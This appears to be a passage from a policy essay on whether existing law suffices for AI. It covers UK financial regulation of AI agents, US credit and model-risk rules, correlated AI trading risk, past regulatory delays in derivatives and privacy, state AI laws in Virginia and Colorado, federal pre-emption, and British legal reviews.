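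The guidance came out two months before the committee's deadline. It probably closed most of the gap for the lender with the arrears assistant, which can now compare its practice with the examples. If the lender has not tested how vulnerable customers fare, it will struggle to argue that it did not know it should. The committee's question about senior managers is harder to answer with examples. They show what the FCA has liked and disliked so far, but a manager deciding whether to launch something unfamiliar still has to judge how much testing is enough. If a firm ignores the examples, the FCA must still prove a breach of the underlying rule.

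Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that on 24 November the FCA said firms must understand how much autonomy their AI agents have and be able to control them in real time, including under stress. Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents, by working out how to recognise an agent and check what its owner has allowed it to do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all.

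Suppose a customer tells her AI agent to find a cheap sofa, and it pays £900 to a fake shop. British law generally makes a bank refund payments the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024, separate rules have made banks reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster. But this customer authorised the agent without seeing the payment, and the fraudster deceived the agent rather than her. Guidance can tell the bank to consider such cases beforehand, but it cannot settle who bears the loss. If the payment rules do not settle it either, a court or the rule-makers will have to.

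Regulators may still have time to act. Although 80 percent of the firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, only 2 percent had any with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or trades.

### American lenders and their models

American law entitles people who are refused credit to an explanation, which the fifteen loan applicants in the earlier example lacked. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify a refused applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. She gets the notice even if she suspects nothing, so she can spot a mistake such as somebody else's debt on her record. The notice does not show how the lender treated other people, which she would need to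 know to prove discrimination.

Old credit scorecards made it easy for lenders to meet their duty to explain a refusal. Each fact about an applicant earned a number of points, so the lender could list the facts that had lost her the most points. A more complex model may respond to combinations of facts. Suppose it rejects people who have changed both their job and their address in the past year, but accepts anyone who has changed only one. An applicant who has changed both could have got the loan by keeping either, so it is unclear which change is the main reason for the refusal. A neural network may contain thousands of such combinations, and the standard methods for explaining its decisions can rank the same facts differently.

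In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders could not use a model's opacity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons for denying credit. In 2023 it added that they could not just pick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form. On this reading, a disclosure duty written long before modern AI limits which models a lender may use. This is one of the best examples of an old rule controlling a new technology, although it does so by ruling out some models that might predict better.

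Regulators also supervise how banks build and use models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Fed calls SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. Under the guidance, banks should check that a model's design makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. People who did not build the model and have enough standing to be heard should challenge it. The same expectations apply to models that banks buy.

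Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for a machine-learning model that predicts defaults. If the model gives a group of borrowers a 4 percent chance of default and 9 percent of them default, the bank knows that something is wrong. A chatbot that explains mortgages produces sentences, which can't be compared with a single number. An agent that moves money may take a different series of steps each time.

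In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators promised to ask banks and the public about AI, through a request for information, before going further.

Easterbrook would probably have approved of the decision not to write standards for something that regulators do not yet understand. Banks must still operate safely, and an examiner can object to a bank's reckless use of a chatbot without any model guidance, so the claim that existing law covers AI still holds. But suppose a bank that assesses overdrafts with an old statistical model is considering an agent that would read each customer's file and decide. The bank would have detailed guidance on testing the old model, but for the less predictable agent it would have only the general duty and the regulators' promise to ask questions. A cautious bank will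 test the agent thoroughly anyway. The guidance mattered most for less cautious banks, and the Bank of England had shown in 2023 that a regulator could write general principles with AI in mind.

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and investment advisers, went further and proposed a rule for firms that used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. These firms would have had to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any conflict of interest that put their interests ahead of investors'. Industry groups objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to cover a spreadsheet, and that brokers already had to act in customers' best interest when making recommendations. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

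The objection about spreadsheets was a good one. The argument about existing duties was less complete, because the broker's duty applies only when there is a recommendation. A trading app that earns money on every trade might learn that one customer tends to trade when she gets an alert late at night. If it sends her an alert that says only "Markets are moving", it may not be recommending anything. In Britain, the FCA could ask whether the app's design caused foreseeable harm without first having to find a recommendation, so whether existing law is enough for that app depends on the country.

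### Outside the perimeter

These duties all apply to firms that the regulators supervise. The *regulatory perimeter* is the boundary around the firms and activities that a regulator has power over. Risks can build up outside it, as they did in the derivatives market before 2008.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told MPs about a firm developing a conversational assistant that would say it could not give advice if customers asked about their personal situation. This is a sensible precaution, because anyone who advises a person on the merits of a particular investment generally needs the FCA's authorisation, and authorised firms must follow rules on suitability. But customers can ask a general chatbot the same question. In a 2025 test, the consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account.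 ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point out that the allowance was £20,000.

If a bank's adviser had made that mistake, the customer could have gone to the ombudsman, and a senior manager might have had to explain it. Someone misled by a general chatbot has to rely on ordinary consumer and contract law. Jake Moffatt won on similar grounds, but he was asking an airline about its own fares, and it is harder to win a claim over a chatbot that discusses everything under a general disclaimer. The strict rules on advice may also be sending people to general chatbots, where they have the least protection. The government plans to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, a plan the FCA welcomed in its April reply. But that Act mainly deals with illegal content and the protection of children, and it seems unlikely to cover a wrong figure for a savings allowance.

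The FCA's November guidance explains where the boundary of regulated activity lies. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company may cross it when its agent stops giving information and starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Providing such services without authorisation can be a crime, so existing law strongly constrains agents that act. Conversations that drift from general information to something close to personal advice are harder to classify, and the FCA admits that the questions are complex when a model draws on what it knows about the user. It also points out that Parliament sets the boundary, so the regulator cannot use guidance to move it if it is in the wrong place.

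Suppliers are the other group outside the regulatory perimeter. In the 2026 survey, firms had bought in or outsourced 53 percent of the AI systems they considered highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79 percent of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers. Each bank has to manage its own suppliers, but one bank can do little about a problem that affects every bank. On 20 October 2025, five days after the FCA and the Bank gave evidence to MPs, a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks and many other companies.

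Parliament had created a remedy in 2023 by giving the Treasury the power to designate suppliers as *critical third parties*. Regulators can then oversee the services that the financial system depends on and set rules for their resilience. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, explained when the regime began operating that if much of the industry depends on one supplier, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The Treasury designated no suppliers until July 2026, when it chose the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

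That met the committee's demand on cloud providers, but the committee had also asked for the major AI providers, and none of the nine companies mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft supply models, but the oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole system. Suppose forty banks build their assistants on one developer's model, and the developer replaces it overnight with a version that gives worse answers about debt. Each bank would have to deal with the consequences for its own customers, and perhaps none would have the bargaining power to get the old version back. The Treasury could designate the developer without new legislation, but rules on resilience are designed mainly for services that stop working, and this one would still be running.

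### Twenty firms selling at once

A supervisor can inspect every firm, find nothing wrong and still miss a danger that arises from what the firms do together. Suppose twenty investment firms hold the same share, and each sensibly limits its daily sales to 2 percent of the share's normal daily trading volume. If selling 10 percent of the daily volume lowers the price by 1 percent, each firm expects its own sales to lower the price by at most 0.2 percent. But if all twenty sell up to their limits on the same day, they sell 40 percent of the daily volume and the price falls by 4 percent.

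The fall may then cause more selling. If the firms' systems together sell another 5 percent of the daily volume for each 1 percent drop, each round of selling causes a further fall half as large as the last. The total fall is 4 + 2 + 1 + ..., or 8 percent, forty times what each firm had planned for. The 2 percent limits might stop this on the first day, but the selling would resume on the second.

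The chance that many firms sell at the same time depends on how similar their decisions are. Suppose twenty firms each use a system that sells on one trading day in twenty. If the decisions are unrelated, one firm sells on an average day, and all twenty will practically never sell together. If the systems all rely on the same AI model reading the same news, all twenty firms could sell together about once a month. A supervisor looking at any one firm would see the same pattern of sales in both cases.

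No firm has broken a rule. Competition law forbids anticompetitive agreements, and these firms have not agreed on anything. The same difficulty arises with landlords who use the same pricing program. Laws against market manipulation do not apply either, since each firm sold because it wanted to sell.

Automated selling has caused trouble of this kind without modern AI. On 6 May 2010 an American firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures, with an instruction to keep its sales to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute. Other firms' programs rapidly traded the same contracts with one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A volume limit that had looked prudent for one firm made the fall worse once other programs reacted. Regulators responded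 with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. Those pauses apply whatever caused the fall, so they would also help if AI systems caused one, but only after prices had begun to drop.

The British authorities know about the problem. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review considered the system level the most important place to watch, because shared dependence on AI creates risks that the supervision of individual firms doesn't cover. The Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations to learn when AI agents might trade as a herd. Hall told MPs that the Bank's stress tests might eventually include AI scenarios. The Bank can run these simulations and tests with its existing powers. It is less clear what it would do if they revealed a danger, since they would not have found any firm breaking a rule. It could ask firms to hold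 more capital, or propose a new rule limiting how many of them relied on one model for trading. Such a rule might be justified even if every firm had complied with the existing ones.

The same pattern can harm borrowers without a crash. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse a given creditworthy applicant is one in ten billion. If they all buy the same scoring model, the chance could be close to one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a supervisor comparing each lender's results with what it had promised would see no difference, and would have to ask all ten where they got their models to find the problem.

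## Waiting or delaying: when the claim put off rules that were needed

A regulator who finds that ten lenders all rely on the same scoring model can propose a new rule at once, or wait to see how much harm the model does. After a disaster almost any wait looks foolish, so hindsight is a poor guide to whether waiting was reasonable. A delay counts as harmful here if it meets three tests:

1. *Foresight.* People could foresee the harm when somebody argued that no new rule was needed.
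2. *Alternative.* Somebody had put forward a rule that could have worked at a tolerable cost.
3. *Match.* The harm then came in a form that this rule would have reduced.

The match test is the easiest to forget. If a town puts off building a flood wall and then burns down, the delay did not cause the damage. All three tests require a known outcome, so it is too early to apply them to the autonomous weapons talks or to the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

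### What waiting is worth

Rinehart and ICLE argue that legislators gain by waiting because they learn in the meantime. A simple example shows when this is true. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a new AI product does $20 million of harm a year and a 60 percent chance that it does none. A rule preventing all the harm would cost companies $5 million a year and would stay in force for ten years, because legislators seldom repeal rules. In two years, everyone will know whether the product is harmful.

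Passing the rule now costs $50 million over the decade. If legislators wait two years and the product proves harmful, the public suffers $40 million of harm and companies then pay $40 million to comply. The chance of that is 40 percent, so the average cost of waiting is $32 million. Waiting therefore costs $18 million less on average, but the harm falls on the early victims.

This assumes that legislators act as soon as they know. If the rule arrives after *d* years, the average cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

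0.4 × (20*d* + 5(10 − *d*)) = 20 + 6*d*

which passes $50 million once *d* is more than five. Newsom signed SB 53 one year after vetoing SB 1047, well inside that limit, but many legislatures take longer.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but don't know which changes they will need. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers have adapted to the technology, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refineries and engine makers had come to depend on. The problem is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. In the formula, waiting improves the evidence but also makes *d* larger.

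Collingridge distrusted forecasts as much as Easterbrook did. Rather than conclude that governments should regulate everything early, he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could cheaply reverse. A rule that expired after two years unless legislators renewed it would cost $10 million at first, then $5 million a year for eight years if the product turned out to be harmful. Its average cost would be $26 million, less than the cost of either waiting or passing the permanent rule. The advantage would shrink if companies had to pay most of their compliance costs at the start.

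For waiting to work, somebody also has to use the time to learn. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, because people feared altered bacteria would escape and cause epidemics. Congress passed none of them. The National Institutes of Health already had safety guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed them as experiments showed the risk was smaller than people had thought. No epidemic came. Waiting worked partly because scientists used the time to run the experiments that would settle the question, and ran them under precautions.

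### Derivatives, 1998 to 2010

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Some trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects *margin*, a deposit against losses. Others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private contracts between two parties, who in the 1990s decided for themselves how much collateral to ask for.

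In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that the sudden failure of a large derivatives dealer could spread through the financial system and end in a taxpayer bailout. It urged Congress to put the largely unregulated dealers owned by securities firms and insurance companies under a federal supervisor.

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), chaired by Brooksley Born, published a *concept release*, a paper asking the public whether the market in privately traded derivatives needed more or fewer rules on matters such as capital, record-keeping, reporting and clearing. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day. They had a serious legal worry, because federal law generally banned futures trading outside exchanges. If a regulator hinted that private contracts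 might be futures, the losing side could try to escape its debts by calling them illegal.

Greenspan went further in testimony that July. He said that, apart from the supervision of dealers under banking and securities law, "regulation of derivatives transactions that are privately negotiated by professionals is unnecessary". He thought existing law was enough to keep dealers sound, and that the contracts themselves needed no law because professionals could look after themselves.

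Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion and had only a few billion dollars of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's creditors together, and fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion. Congress responded that October by barring the CFTC from writing new rules on these contracts for about six months. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which excluded most private derivatives between large parties from the CFTC's authority and left the SEC with little power over them beyond policing fraud.

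The Act also overrode state laws against gambling and against *bucket shops*, businesses that took bets on prices without buying anything. The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011) that old rules against enforcing pure bets on prices had kept speculation in check for more than a century, and that the Act abolished them. If she is right, Congress declined to add new rules and also removed old ones that might have been enough.

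By mid-2008 the face value of private derivatives worldwide had grown from $95 trillion to $673 trillion. A subsidiary of the insurance group AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a regular fee and promises to pay if a bond defaults. It had covered about $79 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages and set aside almost nothing against losses. When the securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its customers demanded collateral it did not have. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required clearing for standardised contracts, margin for many of the others, and reports of every trade.

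This history clearly passes the foresight test. The 1994 warning had named insurers' subsidiaries, and the hedge fund's near-collapse had shown the danger. The alternative test is a closer call. Born had asked questions but had not drafted a rule, and AIG's contracts were custom-made, so a clearing house could not easily have handled them. But exchanges had collected margin for decades, and Congress had a proposal to supervise the dealers.

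The delay in regulating private derivatives did harm, but it accounts for only part of the crisis. A 5 percent deposit on AIG's $79 billion of protection would have tied up almost $4 billion from the start, which would have made the company think harder about selling so much. Trade reports would have shown regulators how much of the risk one company held. However, AIG also lost more than $20 billion by investing cash from its separate securities-lending business in mortgage bonds, and no derivatives rule would have prevented that or the fall in house prices. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded in 2011 that private derivatives had contributed significantly, though its Republican members dissented and put more weight on other causes.

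A federal agency that mostly oversaw savings banks was responsible for supervising AIG as a group, so existing law covered the company on paper. But nobody with the power to limit AIG's swaps paid enough attention to them, so the law was not enough.

### Online privacy, 1998 to 2018

In a 1998 survey of 1,400 websites, the FTC found that more than 85 percent collected personal information and only 14 percent gave any notice of what they did with it. Congress passed a law that year requiring parental consent before websites collected data from children under thirteen. For everyone else, the FTC preferred to let industry write its own codes, and it told Congress in July 1999 that legislation was "not appropriate at this time".

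The commission changed its mind ten months later. A new survey found that only 20 percent of a random sample of busy sites applied, even in part, all four of the principles the commission considered basic: telling people what the site collects, giving them a choice about other uses, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress to make these principles law.

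Congress did not pass the privacy law the FTC had requested, and in October 2001 the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request. He wanted "more law enforcement, not more laws", and increased the staff working on privacy. In 1999 the commission had mostly thought that no law was needed because industry would regulate itself. Muris instead claimed that existing law, namely Section 5 and a few narrower statutes, would be enough if enforced.

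Under Section 5, the FTC could punish a company that broke its own privacy promises, but it had less to enforce against a company that had promised little. It usually could not fine a first offender. It obtained $5 billion from Facebook in 2019 only because the company had violated an earlier settlement. That case followed the discovery that a researcher had passed data on up to 87 million people to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The researcher had gathered the data through a Facebook personality quiz taken by about 270,000 people, and most of the 87 million were friends of those who took it.

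The problem was clearly foreseen, since the FTC's surveys described websites collecting data without telling people. A rule had also been proposed, and the European Union had adopted a stricter one in 1995. It is harder to show that the American proposal would have prevented much. It would have required companies to give people a choice before using their data for a new purpose, and the lack of such a choice is close to what went wrong at Facebook. But people seldom read privacy notices, and a right to choose does little for someone who clicks "agree" to everything.

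Britain had a general privacy law throughout, but the quiz still gathered data on at least a million British users, and the regulator could fine Facebook no more than £500,000. A law like the FTC's might have changed little if it had been enforced as weakly. Stronger law has drawbacks too. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that the EU's 2018 privacy regulation drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

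The delay was probably harmful, though less clearly than with derivatives. The strongest reason to think it did lasting damage is the one Collingridge described, that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established. American companies earned about $8 billion from online advertising in 2000 and about $259 billion in 2024, much of it from ads that depend on tracking people. A rule that would have been a modest constraint on young firms in 2000 now threatens the revenue of some of the largest companies in the world. By 2025 Congress had still not passed a general privacy statute, and about twenty states had written their own.

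### Virginia's veto

People remember both of those histories because they ended badly. Legislators also drop bills that would not have worked, and Virginia's HB 2094 may have been one.

Virginia's bill on high-risk AI would have made developers disclose their systems' limits and performance and the steps taken against discrimination. Its drafters modelled it on Colorado's 2024 law but made it narrower, according to Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025). Governor Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, and the House of Delegates let the veto stand on 2 April. The duties would have begun on 1 July 2026, according to VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025).

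The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained that the General Assembly never analysed whether Virginia law already applied to the harms in question. The complaint was fair to the bill's supporters, but it applied equally to the governor, whose one sentence on existing law did not match any law to any harm. On the same day he signed HB 2124, which extended the state's libel law to synthetic content, so he evidently accepted that old law sometimes needs amending to cover AI.

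Consumer advocates disliked the bill too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* that it was "pleased to see it vetoed" because it had so many loopholes and exemptions. The two sides' objections can both be right, since a bill can be expensive for the firms that comply and still exempt the systems that cause harm.

National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the cost to developers at nearly $30 million. If a wrongful refusal costs the victim about $1,000, as in the earlier bank example, the bill would have had to prevent about 30,000 refusals to pay for itself, or one for every 290 or so Virginians. Losing a job or a flat costs far more than $1,000, so the real number could be much smaller. Firms that only used the systems would also have had costs, which would push the number up. Nobody estimated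 the harm, so neither side could do this calculation properly.

The harm was foreseeable when Virginia's bill was vetoed, because regulators had been describing discrimination by software for years. But it is doubtful that the bill would have helped, since groups that wanted regulation thought it too weak. It would also have been in force for only five months by now, which leaves little time for harm it could have prevented. The veto looks like reasonable restraint so far, mostly because of what happened in Colorado.

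### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad American statute on AI and discrimination. It would have required developers of high-risk systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care against *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful bias in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses would also have had to assess each system's impact regularly. Legislators began trying to revise the law almost at once, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and in 2025 they moved its start from February to 30 June 2026.

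xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act would force developers to rebuild their models to express the state's views, and so violated the right to free speech. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists its other grounds as due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It claimed that the Act itself required developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

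On 27 April a magistrate judge halted enforcement at the parties' joint request, mainly to save them the cost of litigating a law that the legislature was about to change (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). No judge has ruled on any of xAI's arguments. The order therefore does not support Jung's (2026) claim, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that it was the department's first victory over a state AI law.

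Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From January 2027, a business must tell people when software that processes personal data helps decide on their job, home, loan, insurance, schooling or health care. If the decision goes against them, the business must give them a plain description of the software's role within 30 days. They can also have false data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

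These rights address some of the problems of proof that existing law did not. Of the fifteen people whom a screening tool wrongly refused, only five were refused because of the tool, and no court could tell which five. If all fifteen ask for human review, and the staff judge as they did before the tool, five will be approved without anyone suing. A few kinds of organisation, perhaps including some lenders, are exempt if they comply with comparable laws, but a landlord's or employer's tool would raise the same problem of proof. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the Colorado law applies to businesses of any size and to tools that only "guide" or "assist" a decision. California's new rules cover only tools that substantially replace the human decision-maker.

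Refused applicants can ask for review, but the new law no longer requires anyone to check a tool for bias before using it. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. People can still sue under older discrimination law, and the new Act sets out how a tool's developers and users share liability in those cases.

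The case for restraint is strong in Colorado. Most of the state's legislature came to think the 2024 Act unworkable, so the delay fails, or nearly fails, the alternative test. But the two years taught lawmakers about companies' objections and the risk of lawsuits, and little about how the Act would have performed. Because it never took effect, no business wrote an impact assessment under it, and nobody learned whether such assessments find bias. Under the option-value argument, waiting should produce better evidence about harm, but this delay did not.

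The delay may continue. Businesses are still contesting the detailed rules, which the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. His office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says this promise is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months. The April court order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. It gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and bars the state from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge decides. If the rules became final on 1 January and xAI filed on 29 January, the last permitted day, businesses could ignore the law without penalty until at least the middle of February, and probably for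 months, unless the court changes its order.

### Pre-emption

Youngkin and Muris used the claim to stop new law, while supporters of federal pre-emption use it to remove law that states have already made. Pre-emption proposals usually displace AI-specific rules and leave general statutes on fraud, discrimination and injury in force. Residents lose little if the general statutes control a risk well enough, but if they don't, the state's legislators can no longer address it with AI-specific rules.

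The option-value argument is in tension with this. Someone who wants to wait for evidence should welcome states that try different rules, because other legislators can learn from the results. Virginia's veto looks better today because Colorado acted first and struggled. The best reply is that AI developers sell the same model everywhere, so one state's rule about how to train it affects customers in all fifty. That is a strong argument against state rules on training, but it applies less to rules on how a Denver landlord screens tenants.

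In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Jung, who works for the think tank TechFreedom and thinks Congress should set the rules, reports that only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline. By late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws.

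On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme, meaning that it would give way to federal law even though Congress never mentioned pre-emption. Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC chose as its example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC told the FTC that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. A policy statement is guidance, and no court has accepted the FTC's theory, so states can keep enforcing their laws until one does.

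Meanwhile Congress has been working on narrower bills. In June Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state rules on developing AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

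On 23 July the two sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The Act would displace only state laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. General law, rules for businesses that use AI and laws protecting minors would stay in force.

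In exchange, the bill goes well beyond those state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes yearly independent audits for large developers and continuing outside assessment for the very largest. A developer that broke the bill's transparency or auditing rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored its safety plan for a month could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

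The bill would also limit the government in ways its supporters seldom mention. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through that suspension power, so they could no longer use the government's older emergency powers for the purpose. The new official in charge could raise the computing and revenue thresholds by rule, but the summary lists no power to lower them if smaller models became dangerous, the risk Newsom raised in objecting to SB 1047.

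The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace state rules with federal ones, so its pre-emption doesn't rest on the claim that existing law is enough. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, included no replacement. A federal rule can still become outdated, and states could not then improve on it. Trahan seems to have recognised this problem. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies would still face different rules in different states, which they wanted Congress to end.

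Similar disagreements have delayed federal law before. In 2022 a general privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2, then stalled partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's law. Democrats take control of the House in January and still have to negotiate Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act with Republicans. Until Congress passes something or a court rules, state AI laws remain in force.

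## Features of a risk that existing law handles badly

American legislators have mostly argued about existing law one bill at a time. Lawyers and officials in Britain and Australia have instead examined what their existing law would do for someone harmed by an AI system.

### Reviews of British law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, asked the law firm AWO to test British law on three hypothetical cases in which an employer, a mortgage lender or a benefits office used AI and harmed someone. In Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, AWO lawyer Alex Lawrence-Archer said the firm looked for regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress, and realistic ways for people to enforce those rights. He said it found significant gaps.

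In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that safeguards did not extend across the whole economy, drawing partly on desk research, two expert roundtables and a national survey. Hiring was one of its main examples. Discrimination and data protection law cover a job applicant, but no regulator inspects employers' hiring software the way the Financial Conduct Authority inspects banks, so the applicant has to discover the problem and bring the case herself.

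In December 2025 the institute and AWO used four scenarios to do the same for advanced AI assistants, programs that advise people or act for them. In one, an assistant gradually reinforces a user's political leanings until he holds more intolerant views. Tech Policy Press's *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports "poor overall coverage" by the law in all four. According to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025), the institute concluded that the law of England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against the harms.

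Invented cases show how a legal gap arises but not how often it affects people, because the lawyers who invent them choose situations in which somebody gets hurt. People injured by a faulty toaster can claim compensation even though no statute is specific to toasters, so the lack of a British law specific to AI, which was also part of the complaint, does not by itself show a gap.

In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, published a discussion paper on AI and private, public and criminal law. The Commission warned that there may be cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). It also raised the option, which it called radical, of giving AI systems legal personality (Legal Futures, *Law Commission raises "radical"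 option of granting AI legal personality*). Victims could then sue the system itself, but they could not collect damages unless somebody were required to give it money or insurance.

The stated aim of the Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* is to raise awareness and help identify the areas most in need of reform, so neither side can cite it as a verdict on whether existing law is enough to govern AI. The commission has since announced a review of product liability, which the law firm CMS expects to focus on the shortcomings of the current rules.

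### Where Britain stands

Britain's general approach dates from a 2023 white paper, in which the Conservative government set out five principles, such as fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they had. Lord Harper, a member of that government, still defends the approach. In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), he said regulators should balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and opposed a single AI regulator.

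In February 2024 the UK government agreed to MPs' request for an analysis of regulatory gaps, according to Wired-GOV. Labour won the election that July and promised legislation on the most powerful models. In January 2025 ministers agreed with MPs that AI-specific legislation was required and said a consultation would follow shortly (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025), but there is still no bill.

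Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year investigating how far existing law was sufficient to protect human rights, holding ten hearings and receiving over 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the law "patchy and confused". It found that technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot or prevent the harm.

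The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill that would ban some uses, require prior approval for high-risk ones and create an independent regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". If he is right, the committee had good reasons to doubt existing law but no working example of the alternative it proposed.

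Two months later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the most advanced models. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including that officials cannot demand access to a model or halt its deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models only with developers' consent.
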